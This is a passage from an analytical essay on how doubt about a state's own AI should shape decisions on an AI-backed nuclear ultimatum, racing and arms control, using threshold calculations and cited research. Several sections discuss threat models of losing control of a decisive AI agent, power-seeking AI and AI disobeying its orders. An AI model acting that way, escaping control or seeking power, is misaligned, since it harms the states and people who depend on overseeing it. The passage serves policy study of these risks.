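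Human review differs most from the automated checks, but it is slow. If an analyst needs ten minutes to confirm each of 300 targets, 50 analysts need an hour, and a launcher driving at 40 kilometres per hour can travel 40 kilometres in that time. Human reviewers can also share faults, as they did with the wrong label at Minab. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote another chapter of the Perry World House volume, expects competition to make such caution intolerable to states and war to become steadily more automated. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict before people understand what is happening. A government that removes its human checks to gain speed therefore loses its most independent safeguard in the crises that leave it the least time to notice a fault.

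A fallback is a way to carry on or stop safely if the AI fails. It is hard to design one for this plan because stopping after the first wave has struck would leave the government facing an angry nuclear power with whatever weapons remain. Trying the AI on a few real targets first might expose a shared fault, but it would also warn the rival, which could then launch or hide its remaining weapons.

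### Uses that tolerate failure

Most benefits of a lead in AI do not require everything to work at once. If 76% of the batteries a company's AI designs work, the company needs an average of only 1.3 attempts per success and can discard the failures. A disarming strike must destroy every target, so with the same 76% success rate it would have almost no chance of succeeding, even with two attempts per target. A fault in the model might hold up every design team that uses it, but the teams could return to last month's version and lose only a few weeks.

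If the same model ran a country's power grid, banks and hospitals, a common fault could do great damage, so the owner would need some of the same expensive diversity for these civilian uses. But software, research and manufacturing mostly let people find errors and try again, so a country could grow much richer with AI that nobody would trust to disarm a rival. After ten years of faster growth, it could afford more satellites, ships and realistic trials, and could check each new weapon as it went along, though its rivals would also have had those ten years to prepare.

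## How doubt about one's own AI should change plans

The government in the example still has to choose between accepting the settlement its rivals have offered and issuing the ultimatum. Its doubts about its AI matter only if they could change that choice, and a short calculation shows when they would.

### The threshold for acting

Let V_win be the value to the government of an ultimatum that succeeds, V_fail the value of one that fails, and V_settle the value of the settlement. If the ultimatum succeeds with probability q, its expected value is q × V_win + (1 − q) × V_fail. The government should issue it only if this is more than V_settle. Setting the two equal and solving for q gives the threshold:

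q* = (V_settle − V_fail) / (V_win − V_fail)

Suppose a successful ultimatum is worth 100 points, the settlement is worth 60, and a failed ultimatum, which could lead to nuclear war, is worth −400. The ultimatum then has a higher expected value than the settlement only if its probability of success is above 460/500, or 0.92.

The advisers are 95% sure that the plan would succeed if the AI works. If they assume the AI will work, q is 0.95, the ultimatum is worth 75 points on average, and they recommend it. But suppose the AI has only a 90% chance of working, and the plan fails if it doesn't. Then q is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, and the ultimatum is worth 27.5 points, less than half as much as the settlement. The government should then settle, even though its lead is as large as before.

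Decision-makers under pressure may well leave out the 90%. In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, Jacquelyn Schneider describes wargames in which players on the brink of nuclear war, with no good options, received a cyber weapon to use against the enemy's nuclear command network. They were told that the scope and duration of its effects were unclear. Players, especially those who knew least about nuclear strategy, wished this uncertainty away, and their overconfidence made first strikes on nuclear arsenals more likely.

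The answer depends heavily on the values, which are invented here and which nobody can measure precisely. A successful ultimatum is worth 100 in every row below.

| Settlement | Failure | Threshold q* | If the AI is sure to work (q = 0.95) | If it has a 90% chance (q = 0.855) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −400 | 0.92 | Act | Settle |
| 60 | −100 | 0.80 | Act | Act |
| 60 | −2,000 | 0.98 | Settle | Settle |
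| 20 | −400 | 0.84 | Act | Act |
| 80 | −400 | 0.96 | Settle | Settle |

Doubt about the AI changes the decision only in the first row. With the settlement worth 60, it changes the decision if failure is worth between about −176 and −700. If failure would be milder, the government should issue the ultimatum despite its doubts. If failure would be worse, even the advisers' estimate of a 5% chance of failure is enough to rule out the ultimatum.

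Passing a good test could reverse the decision. The threshold requires at least a 96.8% chance (0.92/0.95) that the AI works. The test would have to expose at least 71% of faulty systems for a pass to raise the chance that high, by the earlier formula for the value of a passed test. If it exposes 80% of them, a pass raises q to 0.93 and the government should act. The government should still settle if the test exposes only half, because a pass then raises q to just 0.90.

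The better test adds only 4.3 points on average, less than this reversal might suggest. A government that takes the test, then acts if the AI passes and settles if it fails, can expect 64.3 points, compared with 60 for settling at once. If testing would lose more than 4.3 points through delay or worse terms, the government should accept the settlement without it.

### Whether AI that could defeat rivals would endanger its owner

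The calculation so far assumes that a faulty AI simply doesn't work. Katzke and Futerman consider a worse possibility, that the state loses control of it. They argue that the assumptions of people who want a race for superintelligence imply that the race would be extremely dangerous. They don't estimate how likely a loss of control is.

They reason that an AI able to overwhelm the armed forces of every great power could also threaten the state that built it. A leap too fast for rivals to match would also make losing control more likely, because the developers would have little time to respond. Methods that controlled last month's system may not control a far more capable one, and a race pushes states to move researchers from controlling AI to making it more capable.

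Katzke and Futerman see two other dangers. The first is that rivals who expected to lose their nuclear deterrent might attack the project before it was finished. Tight security would give them more reason to attack, because they couldn't keep up by stealing the technology. The second is that even a perfectly obedient AI would give the few people who controlled it enormous power over their own country, which could make a coup much easier.

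Katzke and Futerman's argument about control depends on several contested premises. A system that can defeat an enemy can't necessarily overpower its owner. A government might gain a decisive advantage from a collection of narrow tools, such as a submarine tracker and a missile interceptor, none of which could take over a country. Katzke and Futerman expect the decisive system to be an agent that pursues goals by itself. This is plausible, since a system that waits for orders might be too slow to keep its advantage, but the definition of a decisive advantage doesn't require it. However, the owner would probably connect such an agent to its own networks and weapons, giving it access that an enemy would fight to prevent.

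AI also may not improve in a sudden leap. If progress is gradual, developers will have more time to learn how to control AI, but rivals will have more time to catch up. People who believe in a decisive lead therefore can't easily assume there will be plenty of time for safety.

Finally, the argument matters only if misalignment is reasonably likely. Barnett and Scher think advanced AI will probably have its own goals, which may make it a fundamentally flawed means of dominating others. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They also quote a review of the evidence that found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

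Even a small risk of losing control of the AI can make settling better than issuing the ultimatum. Suppose the advisers were right that the AI would certainly find the submarines, but using it this way carried a 2% chance of losing control of it, an outcome worth −2,000 points. The ultimatum would then be worth 33.5 points instead of 75, and the government should settle. But settling reduces this risk only if the government also becomes more careful about how it develops and uses the AI.

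An AI might be able to destabilise civilisation without being able to reliably reshape world politics in one side's favour, as Mateusz points out in *counter considerations on ai arms races*, a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis. A government that pursued dominance with such an AI would be taking that risk for something the AI could not deliver.

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that a race would expose the United States to being overtaken, war and losing control of AI. In their view, the risk of war comes partly from states misjudging their own strength. Because AI is so hard to assess, both sides might enter a war expecting to win. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised it.

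They also answer Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy lead would give the United States time to work on safety. They say his plan assumes that China would not start a preventive war, that Washington could then intimidate or disarm Beijing without unacceptable consequences, and that American leaders would use their lead to make AI safe. They especially doubt the last assumption, because the Trump administration has pursued "global AI dominance" while showing little concern for alignment.

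Their case is weaker on the likelihood of preventive war, as they partly concede. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival to stop seemingly harmless computing. They do not think China is clearly racing for superintelligence, but they base that judgment on what it says and does in public.

### If the rivals' AI is equally doubtful

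The advisers may reply that the rivals can't trust their AI either. This is a good answer if AI would decide the contest on both sides, as in a battle between two drone swarms, because the leader would only have to be more reliable than its opponent. But the answer is weak if a rival's deterrent consists of old missiles that work without AI. If ten missiles survive and each has a 50% chance of working, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one does.

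The ultimatum could also succeed if the leader's AI doesn't work, for instance because the rival gives in without a fight. If w is the chance of success in that case, then q is 0.855 + 0.1w. q reaches the threshold of 0.92 only if w is at least 65%, so the advisers would need good evidence that the rival would back down about two times in three when faced with a broken system.

A rival that doubts its own forces may be more dangerous. Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that a nuclear state will be more tempted to use AI in risky ways the less confident it is that its weapons would survive a first strike. An ultimatum backed by submarine-hunting AI would undermine that confidence. The rival might respond by letting untested software detect attacks, or even launch missiles.

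### If waiting would lose the lead

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a belief that a leader in AI may at some point be able to keep its advantage indefinitely. This belief makes delay look reckless because, if it is true, a government that spends months on testing might find that its rival has reached that point first.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state would refuse to wait. The state is 90% confident that it can control superintelligence. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that its rival will build superintelligence, leading to either the rival's dominance or a loss of control, which the state considers equally bad. Building it carries a 10% chance of disaster and holding back a 20% chance, so a state concerned only with its own survival will build. By the same reasoning, it should hold back if its confidence in its own control fell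 below 80%, or if an agreement cut the rival's chance of building superintelligence below 10%.

They think such an agreement is possible because they see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so a state should hold back whenever p is more than 1/9. Even inspections that are far from perfect could provide that much confidence.

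This result depends on how much a state would gain by racing alone. If it got 9 points instead of 2, p would have to be more than one half. If it got more than 10, it would race whatever it expected its rival to do, and the two states would be in a prisoner's dilemma. A state that is sure its AI will work expects to gain more from racing alone, so unjustified confidence can turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

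Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a more detailed model to calculate when a pause would hold. Two states each decide once whether to race for superintelligence or pause, and a winner that has raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for both. Let C be the cost of the catastrophe, measured against the value of winning safely. For evenly matched enemies in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

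- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

A large lead makes the leader more willing to pause and its rival more willing to race. Suppose the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both paused. It would then be willing to pause as long as its rival did, but the rival would race unless C was above about 3.6. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader should pause even though the rival races and the leader's chance of winning falls to 62%. In this range, the advisers are right that pausing may lose the lead, but racing would be worse because of the risk of catastrophe.

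Doubt about one's own AI makes a pause easier to sustain in this model. When the chance of catastrophe from racing rises from 15% to 30%, the value of C above which evenly matched states can sustain a pause falls from about 1.6 to about 0.6. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real states can change course over time, may disagree about the cost of a catastrophe, and could go on developing superintelligence after losing the race. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed.

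The case for the ultimatum depends mainly on whether the settlement would hold. Let c be the chance that the rival breaks it and goes on to gain dominance, which the government considers as bad as a failed ultimatum. The settlement is then worth 60(1 − c) − 400c. If c is more than about 7%, the settlement is worth less than the ultimatum's 27.5 points, and the advisers are right to want to act despite their doubts.

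But the rival would gain dominance only if it broke the settlement and its AI then worked. If the rival has a 20% chance of cheating and its AI has a 30% chance of being good enough to dominate, c is only 6%. The advisers used doubt about the rival's AI as an argument for acting, but here that doubt makes settling safer.

A government that expects to lose its lead also has a reason to settle sooner, because it can probably get better terms while it is still ahead.

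### If the rivals only have to believe in the AI

A threat can succeed even if the weapon behind it would fail, as was probably true of the Polaris missiles. Rivals may also overestimate a state's AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) quotes a finding that Chinese military researchers linked Google DeepMind's abilities to American state power, even though AlphaGo could only play Go.

Suppose the government issues the ultimatum but intends to back down if the rivals refuse. If they give in, it gets 100 points. If they refuse, it has to accept a worse settlement, worth 20. The bluff is better than the original settlement if the rivals give in more than half the time. If there is also a 5% chance that they believe the threat and attack first, which would lose the government 400 points, the bluff is better only if they give in more than 76% of the time.

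A bluff is most likely to work when the demand is modest and rivals lose little by backing down. It also suits deterrence, since rivals can comply with a demand not to attack by doing nothing. Using a bluff to make nuclear powers disarm is much riskier, because the more firmly they believe the AI works, the more reason they have to strike before the leader can use it.

Unlike a deliberate bluffer, who knows the threat is empty, the government in the example doesn't know whether its AI works, so it might carry out the threat and discover the fault too late. A rival that has stolen a copy of the AI could know more about its weaknesses than the government does. Keeping up the bluff would also discourage officials from reporting bad test results, and leaders who hear only the public claims may come to believe them.

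### When too much doubt does harm

Excessive doubt also does harm. Horowitz describes three stages in people's attitudes to a new technology. At first, enthusiasm leads them to trust it more than they should. Then, often after accidents, they trust it less than they should even though it has improved, which he calls a trust gap. Finally, experience brings their expectations into line with how well it works, which he calls calibration. He presents this as a conceptual model and notes that not every technology goes through a period of hype.

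In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. Horowitz cites research finding that this preference probably hurt the Union Army's performance. In surveys almost a decade ago, soldiers who call for air support preferred a crewed aircraft to a drone, even when the two had identical capabilities. AI might detect missile launches faster and give leaders more time to recognise a false alarm, but only if they were willing to use it. Schneider warns that troops who trust none of their AI's output would be unable to respond.

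The threshold formula supports using AI boldly when failure does little harm. Suppose a good AI supply plan is worth 100 points, the old method is worth 60, and a bad AI plan is worth 40 because staff notice the mistakes and start again. The threshold probability that the AI plan is good is then (60 − 40)/(100 − 40), or one third. An officer who insisted on the 92% required for the ultimatum would needlessly give up a large benefit.

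Even so, Horowitz thinks a small trust gap can be useful in detecting missile attacks, because it guards against excessive trust. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly judged the warning to be a malfunction and reported it as one. An officer who trusted the system more might have relayed the warning.

### How to rely on AI in stages

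A government that can't yet confirm that its AI is reliable should prefer steps it can reverse. It could ask for one limited concession, such as inspection of a single data centre, and offer something in return. If success is worth 70 points and failure leaves the government with a settlement worth 40, the attempt needs only a 67% chance of success to be worthwhile, and 85.5% is easily enough. This approach would make use of the kind of lead Mateusz describes, in which AI might strengthen a state's negotiating position without letting it dictate terms. He notes that the United States failed to achieve its aims in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents.

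Some steps are harder to reverse than they look. If the government withdraws a public ultimatum, the rival will still remember the threat and may keep its submarines at sea.

The government should rely more on its AI only as evidence of the AI's reliability grows. By the rule of three, 30 trials without a failure would justify a use that can tolerate one failure in ten, and 300 would justify one that can tolerate one in a hundred. The submarine hunt requires about 3,600. The government should set these requirements before it sees the results, since in a crisis it will be tempted to lower them. It should also return to an earlier stage of reliance when it upgrades the AI or conditions change.

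The government also needs forces and institutions that can work without the AI, and these become harder to keep as AI spreads. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how, once AI sets the pace of operations, people need still more AI to keep up and hand over control through many small decisions that each seem sensible. To counter this, commanders could hold regular exercises with the AI switched off and keep enough trained staff to run essential services by older methods. That would cost money and slow some operations, but the government could still defend itself if its AI failed. By Horowitz's reasoning, a government that trusts its nuclear forces to survive an attack would also be less tempted to take risks with AI.

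Good fallbacks reduce the harm from failure, which lowers the threshold for acting. If they reduced the harm of a failed ultimatum from 400 points to 150, the threshold would fall to 0.84, and the government would be justified in acting at 0.855. But the rival's missiles would cause most of that harm, and being able to run power stations by hand would do little to stop them.

Test results help only if they reach the people who decide. Suppose three offices stand between the testers and the head of government, and each passes on bad news 70% of the time, so that only about 34% of bad results get through. Even if the test exposes 80% of faulty systems, a leader who hears of no problem should put the chance of success at only 0.88 and settle. A leader who assumes that every failure would have been reported will estimate 0.93 and wrongly issue the ultimatum.

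Testers should be able to report failures directly to the head of government, and developers should not control the testers' budget or careers. Leaders also need enough training to understand the reports. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge and experience of AI tend to be overconfident in it.

Finally, the government should keep open the agreements it would want if its AI failed. It has to arrange these in advance, because rivals who learn of a failure will have less reason to offer good terms. Some agreements are worth having whether or not the AI works. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, and sixty countries have endorsed a declaration on the responsible military use of AI. If the government isn't ready to accept the settlement, it could at least ask for more time or sign the parts that don't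 depend on who is ahead.

### How much to disclose about tests

Openness about testing could make such agreements easier to reach, but it could also reveal weaknesses. If the government publishes a fault in its missile defence, rivals can exploit it. If it publishes only successes, rivals may doubt the results, or believe them and prepare to strike first.

Arms control has always faced a similar problem. Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms agreements are rare mainly because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance may reveal enough to threaten a state's security. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe find that agreements have the best chance when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and the technology isn't widely used in the armed forces and the economy.

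Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general fails both conditions, but they think a superintelligence project would meet them. It would need enormous data centres that are easy to recognise, and a state could keep these apart from the computers that run its military AI. Inspectors could then check the project's size without learning when the submarine hunter fails. This may be too optimistic, since companies sell versions of the models they are developing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which inspectors would find much harder to monitor.

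What a government should share depends on who would benefit. If its AI overlooks launchers under a certain kind of netting, the government should keep that secret at least until it fixes the problem. But a method of keeping AI within its orders could protect everyone, because no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues compare sharing such a method to the American decision during the Cold War to share information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They think sharing safety research would also signal a wish to cooperate.

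The comparison is imperfect because better control can make an AI more useful as a weapon, whereas a better lock doesn't make a warhead more destructive. The government might therefore share ways to detect that an AI is disobeying before it shares ways to make one more effective.

The government will sometimes have to decide whether to disclose an accident. If one of its drones malfunctioned and strayed across a border, admitting the malfunction would reveal something about its weaknesses to the rival, but if it said nothing, the rival might conclude that it had sent the drone on purpose. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement about incidents at sea, as a forum for states to share information about military systems that use machine learning.
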